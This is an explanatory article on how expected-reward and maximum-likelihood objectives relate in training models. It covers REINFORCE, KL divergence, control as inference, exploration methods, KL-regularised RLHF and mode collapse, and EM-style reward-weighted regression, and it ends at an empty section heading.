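# Reinforcement learning as inference: how reward maximisation and maximum likelihood form one family of training objectives

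## Expected reward and likelihood, and how each is optimised

Reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood are two ways of training a machine-learning model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In maximum likelihood, someone supplies correct outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce them. Developers of large language models commonly use maximum likelihood first, on worked examples, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

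"Reinforcement learning as inference" is a line of work that describes reinforcement learning in terms of probability theory. For years it connected reward maximisation and maximum likelihood but treated them as separate problems. Papers from 2025 and 2026 connect them more closely for tasks where an output can only pass or fail. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms each raise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, though the function differs between algorithms. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, and Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, each built a family of objectives that runs from expected reward to likelihood. These results rely on a few definitions and one identity from calculus.

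### Rollouts and the success probability

Given an input x, such as a maths problem, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output text y. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability distribution over the next token, samples a token from it, and repeats until it samples an end marker. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

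A rollout is one complete output sampled in this way, including any reasoning. The reasoning text before the answer is the rationale, z. Training data often contain final answers but no reasoning. In that case z is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the outcome but the data don't include a correct value for it. A verifier is a program or rule that marks a rollout correct or incorrect, for instance by comparing its final number with a reference answer.

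The success probability p is the chance that one rollout for a given input is correct. If a is the only correct answer,

p = Σ π(z | x) π(a | x, z),

where the sum runs over all rationales z. Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem. It takes the first 30% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time; it takes the second 70% of the time and succeeds 10% of the time. Then p = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31. For a real model nobody can carry out this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible rationales of 100 tokens, so in practice one samples some rollouts and counts the correct ones.

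Engineers often let a model try a problem several times, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct. If each rollout is correct with probability p, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k. When p = 0.01, pass@100 is about 0.63.

Substituting the observed success rate for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. For example, when p = 0.5 and k = 2, the true value is 0.75. With two samples, the observed rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the resulting estimates average 0.625. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) gives an unbiased estimator. If c of n rollouts are correct, the estimate is the share of all k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct rollout, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

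Averaged over many problems, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this point in arguing for reporting the whole pass@k curve. If training raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to zero on another, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

### The two objectives

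Maximum likelihood starts from example pairs of inputs and outputs and looks for the parameters that make the sum of log π(y | x) over the examples as large as possible. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum. It also makes neglect expensive: an example with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum, one with probability 0.001 contributes −6.9, and there is no floor. (Logarithms here are natural.)

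Language models are usually trained for maximum likelihood through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People or another model write example responses, and training raises the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. Every step in that calculation is a smooth function of the parameters θ, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient for each example. When the data include only an answer and not the rationale, the log-likelihood for one input is log p, where p is the model's total probability of reaching that answer through any rationale. The log-likelihood objective is the average over inputs, E[log p].

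Reinforcement learning looks instead for the parameters that maximise expected reward. In its general form it covers long interactions with an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for training reasoning models, is much simpler: one input, one rollout, and one reward at the end, 1 if the verifier marks the rollout correct and 0 if it does not. The expected reward for an input is then

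1 × p + 0 × (1−p) = p,

and its average over inputs, E[p], is the expected-reward objective. Lin and Ie prove the same thing from the sum over rationales: multiplying each term by a 0/1 reward deletes the wrong answers and leaves exactly the terms that make up p.

### Gradients through a random draw

Both objectives are smooth functions of θ, but p cannot be calculated directly, and the reward of a sampled rollout, which can be, does not vary smoothly with θ. A small change in θ shifts the probability of each token, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to another, and the verifier's reward changes only if the token does. The gradient of that reward is therefore zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through it provides no useful training signal. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) explain in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that backpropagation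 suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters.

Some random draws can be written as differentiable functions of their parameters. A normally distributed number, for example, equals its mean plus its standard deviation times independent noise, and one can differentiate this with the noise held fixed. A choice among discrete tokens has no differentiable expression of this kind.

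The standard answer is the REINFORCE estimator, which comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π, which is the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm. For one input, with r(y) the reward of output y and sums over all outputs:

∇E[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x)

= Σ r(y) π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)

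= E[r(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The first line differentiates the expected reward, in which only π depends on θ. The second replaces ∇π with π ∇log π. The third writes the result as an average over the model's own outputs, which can be estimated by sampling. The estimate is the mean, over the sampled rollouts, of each one's reward times its score function ∇log π(y | x), so it doesn't require a derivative of the reward.

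The score function is also what SFT computes for an example response, so with 0/1 rewards, REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the model's own correct rollouts, with the incorrect ones counting as zeros in the mean. Davis and Recht emphasise this resemblance and conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will help.

The estimate is right on average and often very noisy. To reduce the noise, algorithms subtract a number b, the baseline, from the reward and use (r − b) ∇log π. This leaves the average unchanged because the score function itself averages to zero:

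Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

Williams proved that the estimate stays unbiased for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output. A common choice is the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same input, which estimates p. The update then raises the probability of correct rollouts and lowers that of incorrect ones.

Schulman and colleagues write that the expected reward is "generally" a good baseline, but it can sometimes increase the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ that sets the success probability p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The true gradient of p is p(1−p), and the score is 1−p after a success and −p after a failure. At p = 0.9 the true gradient is 0.09. With no baseline, the estimate is 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With the expected reward as the baseline, b = 0.9, the estimate is 0.01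 after a success and 0.81 after a failure, which has the same mean but a far larger spread. With b = 0.1, the estimate is 0.09 every time. Williams had already pointed out that the variance-minimising baseline is in general not the mean reward, and that this baseline is harder to estimate than the mean reward.

A baseline of this kind affects only the noise, whatever its value, but rescaling the reward by a quantity that depends on p can turn one objective into another. GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, rescales the reward in this way when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

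### Two orders of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The first distribution supplies the weights, so the order matters. Suppose the data D gives each of two outputs probability 0.5, and a model M puts most of its probability on the first.

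| Model's probability for the second output | KL(D‖M) | KL(M‖D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

The forward KL, which puts the data first, grows without limit as the model drops an output that occurs in the data. The reverse KL, which puts the model first, levels off at log 2, because the model hardly ever produces the dropped output and the weight on that term vanishes. The forward order is therefore usually called "mode-covering" and the reverse order "mode-seeking". These labels describe what happens when a model cannot match its target or training stops early. A model flexible enough to match D exactly brings both divergences to zero.

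SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(D‖M), which equals a term that depends only on the data, minus the average log-probability that the model gives to the data. Lowering the divergence is therefore the same as raising the likelihood, which *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states as a proposition. The forward KL needs samples from the target distribution, which in SFT are the example responses. The reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it suits methods that, like reinforcement learning, have no correct outputs to copy.

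### A lower bound on log p

When the rationale is hidden, log p is the logarithm of a huge sum, and a sample average of the terms does not give an unbiased estimate of its logarithm. Statisticians usually get round this with the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Choose any distribution A over rationales that covers every rationale able to lead to the answer, and rewrite the sum as an average under A:

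log p = log E[π(z, a | x) / A(z)], with z drawn from A.

Jensen's inequality holds that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm curves downwards. Therefore

log p ≥ E[log π(z, a | x) − log A(z)].

The right-hand side is the ELBO, and we can estimate both it and its gradient by sampling. It is lower than the left-hand side by KL(A‖posterior), where the posterior is the model's distribution over rationales given the answer a. The bound is exact when A is that posterior.

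*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the simplest option and sets A to the model's own distribution over rationales before it sees the answer. The bound becomes the average of log π(a | x, z) over sampled rationales. Suppose two rationales are equally likely and lead to the answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Then p = 0.5 and log p = −0.69, while the bound is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20. The posterior probabilities of the two rationales are 0.9 and 0.1, and the gap of 0.51 is the forward KL from the first row of the table.

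The ELBO also shows how SFT on worked solutions relates to the log-likelihood objective. In this case A is the distribution of the human annotators' rationales, and Lin and Ie show that SFT maximises the resulting lower bound on log p. With one annotated rationale per problem, the SFT loss is −log p plus a penalty, which is large when the model is much more likely to reach the answer by another route. SFT therefore trains the model both to get the right answer and to follow one particular derivation of it.

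### One task, two objectives

A set of problems with a verifier thus allows two objectives, the expected reward E[p] and the expected log-likelihood E[log p]. They rank models the same way on a single problem, because the logarithm is increasing, but can rank them differently across several. Suppose one model solves an easy problem with probability 0.98 and a hard one with probability 0.1, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first has the higher expected reward (0.54 against 0.50), but the second has the higher average log-likelihood (−0.69 against −1.16). The gradient of expected reward averages ∇p over the problems, while the gradient of log-likelihood averages ∇p / p. Tajwar and colleagues hold that likelihood is the principled objective and that people use expected reward only because sampling prevents differentiation. Davis and Recht, using much the same algebra, see no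 reason to prefer any rescaling of p to p itself.

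## Treating reward as evidence: the RL-as-inference framework

The RL-as-inference framework, also known as control as inference, is older than the pass/fail results and more general, since it covers tasks with many steps and rewards of any size. One assumes that an agent has behaved optimally and infers which actions it probably took, rather than searching for the actions that earn the most reward. The rewards serve as evidence about the actions, and Bayes' rule uses that evidence to give each action a probability.

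The standard account is Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). Todorov, Toussaint, Kappen, Ziebart and Rawlik had earlier worked out much of the same mathematics under other names, such as KL control and stochastic optimal control.

### Optimality as a random variable

At each step t of a task, an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. For a robot, the state might be the position of its joints and the action a command to its motors. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from the first step to the last.

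Levine adds a variable O for each step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 otherwise, and defines its probability as

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β).

The positive number β is the temperature. The right-hand side is a probability only if no reward is above zero, and subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this. At β = 1, a step with reward 0 is optimal with probability 1, and a step with reward −2 is optimal with probability about 0.14.

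Nothing in probability theory requires this definition, and Levine admits that it may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first. Its merit is that multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents, so the probability that every step is optimal depends on the total reward. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(τ | all steps optimal) ∝ P(τ under the dynamics) × exp(total reward/β).

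Under deterministic dynamics, each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. The first factor is therefore the same for every possible trajectory from a given starting state, so their relative probabilities depend only on reward. If one trajectory's total reward is 1 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as probable at β = 1 and 22,000 times as probable at β = 0.1.

### Working backwards to a policy

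The agent needs a policy π(a | s), a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In this framework the policy is the probability of the action given the state and given that all steps from now on are optimal. (Once the state is known, the past has no further bearing on the choice.)

To find it, let m(s, a) be the probability that every step from the present one to the end is optimal, if the agent is in state s and takes action a. At the last step this is just exp(r(s, a)/β). At any earlier step the present action must be optimal and so must everything after it:

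m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and m(s′) is the average of m(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available there. Starting from the last step and working backwards, one can fill in every value. Statisticians call these quantities backward messages and use the same procedure on hidden Markov models. By Bayes' rule, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to m(s, a).

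Taking logarithms makes the link to ordinary reinforcement learning visible. Write Q(s, a) for β log m(s, a) and V(s) for β log m(s), leaving out a constant that depends only on the number of actions. Under deterministic dynamics,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

The first two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same first line, but its V(s) is the largest of the Q values, while the soft version combines all of them. If two actions have Q values of −1 and −2, then at β = 1, V is −0.69 and the policy takes the better action 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, V is −1.00 and the policy takes the better action 99.995% of the time.

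Inference is exact here in a useful sense: the agent can reproduce the posterior over trajectories simply by following π. Learning that a step was optimal does not change what we believe about the dynamics, because the action could have had only one outcome. Minimising the KL divergence from the agent's trajectories to the posterior is the same as maximising

E[total reward] + β × E[total entropy of π],

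where the entropy of π in a state, −Σ π log π, measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This objective defines maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. As β goes to zero, the entropy term disappears and expected reward remains.

### Why exact inference relies on luck

If an action can have several outcomes, the same backward recursion gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)],

with the average taken over next states. The exponential gives the best outcomes most of the weight. Suppose an agent must choose between two lotteries at β = 1. Lottery A costs 3 or 5, with equal chances. Lottery B costs nothing with probability 0.1 and costs 10 with probability 0.9.

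| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −4 | −9 |
| Q under exact inference | −3.57 | −2.30 |
| Chance of being chosen under exact inference | 22% | 78% |
| Q with the dynamics held fixed | −4 | −9 |
| Chance of being chosen with the dynamics held fixed | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Exact inference favours B, even though its average reward is 5 lower. This is the correct answer to the question posed. If we learn that the agent's step was "optimal", B is the likelier explanation, because one time in ten it gives a reward of 0, which is certain to count as optimal. But the answer is a poor guide to action, because conditioning on optimality changes the odds of the lottery as well as the choice of lottery. Given success with B, the chance of the lucky draw rises from 10% to 99.96%.

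Levine describes the resulting agent as one that believes it can influence the dynamics, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the altered probabilities and the true ones. For lottery B, the penalty for treating the good outcome as almost certain is about log 10, or 2.3, which is less than the loss from playing A. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse because it pushes the value of each lottery towards its single best outcome. Under deterministic dynamics, a low temperature instead recovers ordinary reinforcement learning.

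Levine's repair uses variational inference, which replaces a posterior with the closest member of a restricted family of distributions. The family consists of all trajectory distributions that the agent could actually produce: any policy is allowed, but the dynamics must be the true ones. Maximising the evidence lower bound within this family brings back the maximum-entropy objective, now for random dynamics, since the transition probabilities in the numerator and denominator of the bound cancel. The first line of the soft Bellman equation becomes

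Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

which uses the plain average of the next state's value. The agent now chooses lottery B only 0.7% of the time.

The repair makes the framework less elegant, because the family no longer contains the true posterior and the bound stays below the log-probability it is meant to approximate. In the lottery example, with both choices equally likely beforehand, the log-probability of optimality is −2.75 and the best value of the bound is −4.69. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is therefore an approximation to the inference problem, and it is the better method because its solution uses the actual odds.

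Several well-known algorithms can be derived from this bound. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) classifies them by how they search for the approximate posterior. Differentiating the bound gives the REINFORCE estimator with −β log π(a | s) added to each reward, which favours actions that are improbable under the current policy. Learning Q with a neural network gives soft Q-learning, and combining the two approaches gives soft actor-critic, a popular method in robotics and simulated control. Two planning methods differ only in how they define optimality. The cross-entropy method counts a trajectory as optimal if its reward exceeds a threshold, whereas model-predictive path-integral control uses the exponential of the reward.

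*VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) raises a separate problem: maximum-entropy methods have trouble learning deterministic policies, although a fully known task always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. An entropy bonus can also change which path looks best. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and then press one of the ten buttons inside. In the first room, one button gives a reward of 0 and the other nine give −100. In the second, every button gives −1. The best plan is to enter the first room and press the button with reward 0. At β = 1, however, the second room's soft value is −1 + log 10, or 1.30, against 0 for the first, so the agent enters the second room 79% of the time. VIREL ties the temperature to the error in the agent's value estimates, measured by how far they are from satisfying the Bellman equation. The policy is random while the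 estimates are poor and becomes deterministic as they improve.

### Uncertainty about the environment

Holding the dynamics fixed is straightforward for an agent that knows them, but most reinforcement learning agents start without knowing the dynamics, the rewards or both, and have to learn by acting. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the popular framework leaves this uncertainty out of the inference, and that its "posterior" therefore has little to do with what a Bayesian agent should believe.

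Their example is a row of N buttons that the agent can press over many rounds. The first button always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. The remaining buttons give slightly less than 1. A single press of the second button reveals which case holds, so with enough rounds ahead the best plan is to press it immediately. Compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start, this plan loses 3 in total if the reward is −2 and nothing if it is 2, so the average loss, called the regret, is 1.5.

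Practical versions of the framework put the agent's current estimate of each reward into the exponential. The estimate for the second button is 0, the average of 2 and −2. With 100 buttons and β = 1, the resulting policy presses that button about once in 270 rounds, even though it has a 50% chance of being the best one. At β = 0.1, the policy presses it about once in two million rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the regret of soft Q-learning grows in proportion to the number of buttons even at the best temperature.

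An old method called Thompson sampling does much better. In each round, the agent draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs and acts as though it were real. It soon draws the case in which the second button gives a reward of 2, presses that button and learns what reward it actually gives. The method's average regret is 2, regardless of the number of buttons.

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a fix, K-learning, that stays closer to the framework. K-learning averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs, whereas soft Q-learning takes the exponential of the average. At β = 0.1, the second button's weight is half of exp(20) plus half of exp(−20), or about 240 million, compared with 22,000 for the first button. The agent therefore presses the second button 99% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues put the regret at no more than 2.2.

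This is the same average of exponentials that made lottery B attractive, but here it averages over unknown facts about the environment instead of chance outcomes. The agent can learn these facts, so optimism about them reduces its reward only until it has checked, whereas optimism about a lottery keeps losing money because the odds never change. For longer tasks, K-learning uses a soft Bellman equation with a bonus added to each reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent repeats the same action in the same state.

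O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row at each step, moving left without penalty or right with a small penalty. The only positive reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent that explores by choosing actions at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes to learn this. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on large grids, but soft Q-learning did not, whether the methods used simple tables of values or small neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the standard framework perform extremely well where exploration is not the difficulty.

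*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) later showed that an agent using its true beliefs can still explore poorly if it considers separately how likely each action is to be optimal. The paper's example is a chain of states whose last state holds a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. At each earlier state, the agent can move right for a tiny penalty or leave with no penalty, and moving right is optimal with probability one half. An agent that acts on that probability moves right half the time at each state, so with 20 states it reaches the end about once in half a million episodes.

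The agent's choices have to be consistent with each other. Going right a few times and then leaving cannot be optimal in any possible world, because the only reason to start along the chain is the prize at the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore define optimality for a state and an action together, as the probability that the best policy reaches that state and takes that action. Under this definition, an agent that has moved right once should keep going right to the end. It needs two episodes on average to reach the last state.

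Computing this probability exactly is usually infeasible, so they approximate it with a method called VAPOR. It chooses how often to visit each state-action pair, λ, by maximising

Σ λ × (expected reward + σ √(−2 log λ)),

where σ is the agent's uncertainty about the reward of that pair. The second term is a bonus for going where the agent is uncertain and would otherwise seldom go. It amounts to an entropy bonus with a separate temperature for every state-action pair. Requiring all the temperatures to be equal gives something very close to K-learning.

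VAPOR learned larger DeepSea grids faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks matched a standard agent's best score in about half as many frames. It needed about two-thirds as many frames as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning can therefore still be treated as inference despite the objection, but the exponential of the reward no longer defines optimality. The entropy bonus now comes from an approximation to the agent's beliefs about which policy is best.

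### Language models: the reference model as prior

A language model writing an answer is a simple case for the framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. Because the dynamics are deterministic and known, the lottery problem does not arise, and we can treat a whole rollout y as a single action. The problem can return when the model acts as an agent and a website or a user replies unpredictably.

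The prior also changes. Levine assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand, but almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish. Developers start from a trained model, which already assigns sensible probabilities to texts. Let π_ref be this reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence, the posterior is

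π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Developers had arrived at the same place without the Bayesian argument. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a learned score of human preferences, they commonly maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain where this penalty comes from. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

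J(π) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

= −β E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(y)/β)))]

= β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Since Z does not depend on π, maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from π to the posterior π*, and the optimum is π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectories.

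When a verifier gives correct rollouts a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of 0, each correct rollout's weight is multiplied by exp(1/β) and each incorrect one's stays the same, so the odds of success rise by the same factor. If the reference model succeeds with probability 0.01, the posterior's success probability is 0.027 at β = 1 and 0.996 at β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, the posterior becomes the reference model restricted to its correct rollouts.

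Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. Suppose the reference model solves a problem one time in a million. At β = 0.05, the posterior solves it 99.8% of the time. But a training run that samples a thousand rollouts will almost certainly produce no correct one, so the model will learn nothing about how to reach that target. Other methods can aim at the same target. The simplest is filtering, which samples from the reference model and discards unacceptable outputs.

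Korbak and colleagues go on to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about the whole procedure. Pure reward maximisation puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and in earlier experiments on translation, summarisation and dialogue, the text became repetitive or less fluent. Generative Distributional Control minimises the forward KL divergence to a target distribution instead of maximising expected reward, yet its results are comparable to those of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They infer that KL-regularised reinforcement learning works because it matches a distribution. They also list what their account leaves unexplained, including why reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The account also gives little guidance on how to choose β.

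The objective J is also, up to the factor β, an evidence lower bound on the log-probability of optimality. This may suggest that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is already a kind of maximum likelihood training, but the likelihood in question belongs to the reference model. Take pass/fail rewards and subtract 1, so that they are 0 and −1. The probability of optimality is then

p_ref + (1 − p_ref) exp(−1/β),

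where p_ref is the reference model's success probability. As β goes to zero this tends to p_ref, and its logarithm to log p_ref. Training never changes that number. It adjusts π, which plays the part of the approximate posterior, until the bound is as tight as possible. In the log-likelihood objective E[log p], by contrast, p is the success probability of the model being trained, and training raises it. The framework thus has both a reward and a likelihood in it, yet maximising J does not maximise the likelihood.

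### How the optimum can lose diversity

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined the optimum more closely and found that it is often narrow. Dividing the posterior probability of one output by that of another cancels Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

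When rewards are graded, small differences in reward have enormous effects on the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if the reference model assigns two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the better one about 10^43 times as probable, so the other is practically never sampled.

When two answers have equal rewards, as two correct answers to a maths problem do, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. If the reference model produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, and weakening the penalty by lowering β doesn't change that ratio.

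If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the temperature β determines which output is more likely. In one simulation, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the more likely output would change at β ≈ 0.13, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

When correct answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's balance among them, so "collapse" overstates the effect. In practice, training can lose that balance. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up printing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

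The shape of the optimum does not fully explain this, because the optimal model would still print both numbers. A more likely reason is that the objective barely penalises dropping one of them. If the reference model were evenly split between 1 and 2, a model that always printed 1 would incur a penalty of β log 2, which is 0.0007 at β = 0.001, against a reward of 1. Chance fluctuations in the sampled rollouts could easily push a model that far, and once it stops printing 2, no rollouts containing 2 remain to be rewarded.

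Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum treats all good outputs alike. It takes the good output z that the reference model finds most probable and gives every other good output y the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Rarer outputs get larger rewards, by exactly the amount needed to make the posterior probabilities equal. With this change, the model in many runs printed 1 and 2 about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model trained on open-ended requests, gave an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer with GRPO and between 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Only the larger gain is clearly more than noise. MARA also scored higher on a reward model not used in training.

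Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead attribute the loss of diversity to the mode-seeking character of the reverse KL divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target distribution needs to change, because a flexible enough model reaches it whether training minimises the reverse or the forward KL. Real training stops well before the model reaches the target, so the choice of KL can still affect which outputs survive. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that replacing the penalty with KL(π_ref‖π) produces a different family of optima, which can be just as narrow.

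*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under KL regularisation, every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The paper presents this as proof that KL regularisation prevents collapse. The result is true and doesn't contradict the argument above, though it seems to, because a probability of 10^−43 is still above zero.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The log-likelihood gradient involves a similar division, but by the model's overall probability of success on an input.

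## Earlier methods that joined reward and likelihood

In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the likelihood comes from a frozen reference model. Several methods published between 1997 and 2018 instead used likelihood to train the learning model itself, and used reward to choose the outputs it learned from. They were developed for robots, translation systems and programs that follow instructions. Most were meant as alternatives to the policy gradient (REINFORCE and its relatives), which is noisy and provides almost no signal when the model seldom earns reward.

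### Reward as a probability of success

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton proposed in 1989. The rule can make large changes to the parameters at once, whereas a gradient method takes small steps. They showed conditions under which the rule is still guaranteed to increase the average reward. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables.

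The idea is to read a reward between 0 and 1 as a probability. If output y "succeeds" with probability r(y), the model's overall chance of success is E[r]. The logarithm of E[r] is then a log-likelihood in which y is the hidden variable, so the evidence lower bound applies. For any distribution A over outputs,

log E[r] = log Σ A(y) × π(y) r(y)/A(y) ≥ Σ A(y) log(π(y) r(y)/A(y)).

EM alternates between two steps:

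- **E-step:** hold the policy π fixed and choose the A that makes the bound exact, which is A(y) = π(y) r(y)/E[r].
- **M-step:** hold A fixed and choose the policy that maximises Σ A(y) log π(y).

The M-step is maximum likelihood training on the model's own outputs, weighted by reward. A full cycle cannot lower log E[r], because the bound equals log E[r] after the E-step, the M-step can only raise the bound, and log E[r] is always at least as high as the bound.

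Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and their rewards are 0.9 and 0.3. The average reward is 0.6, so the E-step gives the better action a weight of 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75. If the policy is just a table of probabilities, the M-step copies these weights into it. Over three cycles, the better action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.9, then 0.96, with no step size to choose. Adding a positive constant to both rewards slows this down. If the constant is 10, the first cycle raises the probability only to 0.51, even though the best action is the same and the derivation still holds, since it only requires that rewards not be negative.

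Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied this approach to robots. In operational space control, a controller finds motor commands that move part of the robot, such as its hand, in a desired way. They objected that most existing algorithms were too slow, did not scale to interesting robots, or required trying out random policies, which a physical machine cannot safely do. They generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework into reward-weighted regression. When the policy is a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the state, the M-step becomes a weighted least-squares fit. If a robot in one state tries commands of 1, 2 and 3 and earns rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the new mean command is the reward-weighted average, 2.5, which is within the range already tried.

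With 0/1 rewards, the E-step keeps only the correct rollouts, and for a single input the objective is log p, where p is the probability of a correct rollout. With several inputs, the same EM derivation can lead to two objectives, depending on whether we take the logarithm before or after averaging over inputs. Suppose a model solves two problems with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If we pool all the rollouts and normalise once, the easy problem gets 90% of the weight, and the objective is the logarithm of the average p, which is highest wherever expected reward is highest. If we normalise separately for each problem, each gets half the weight, and the objective is the average of log p, which is the log-likelihood objective.

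### A target around the reference output

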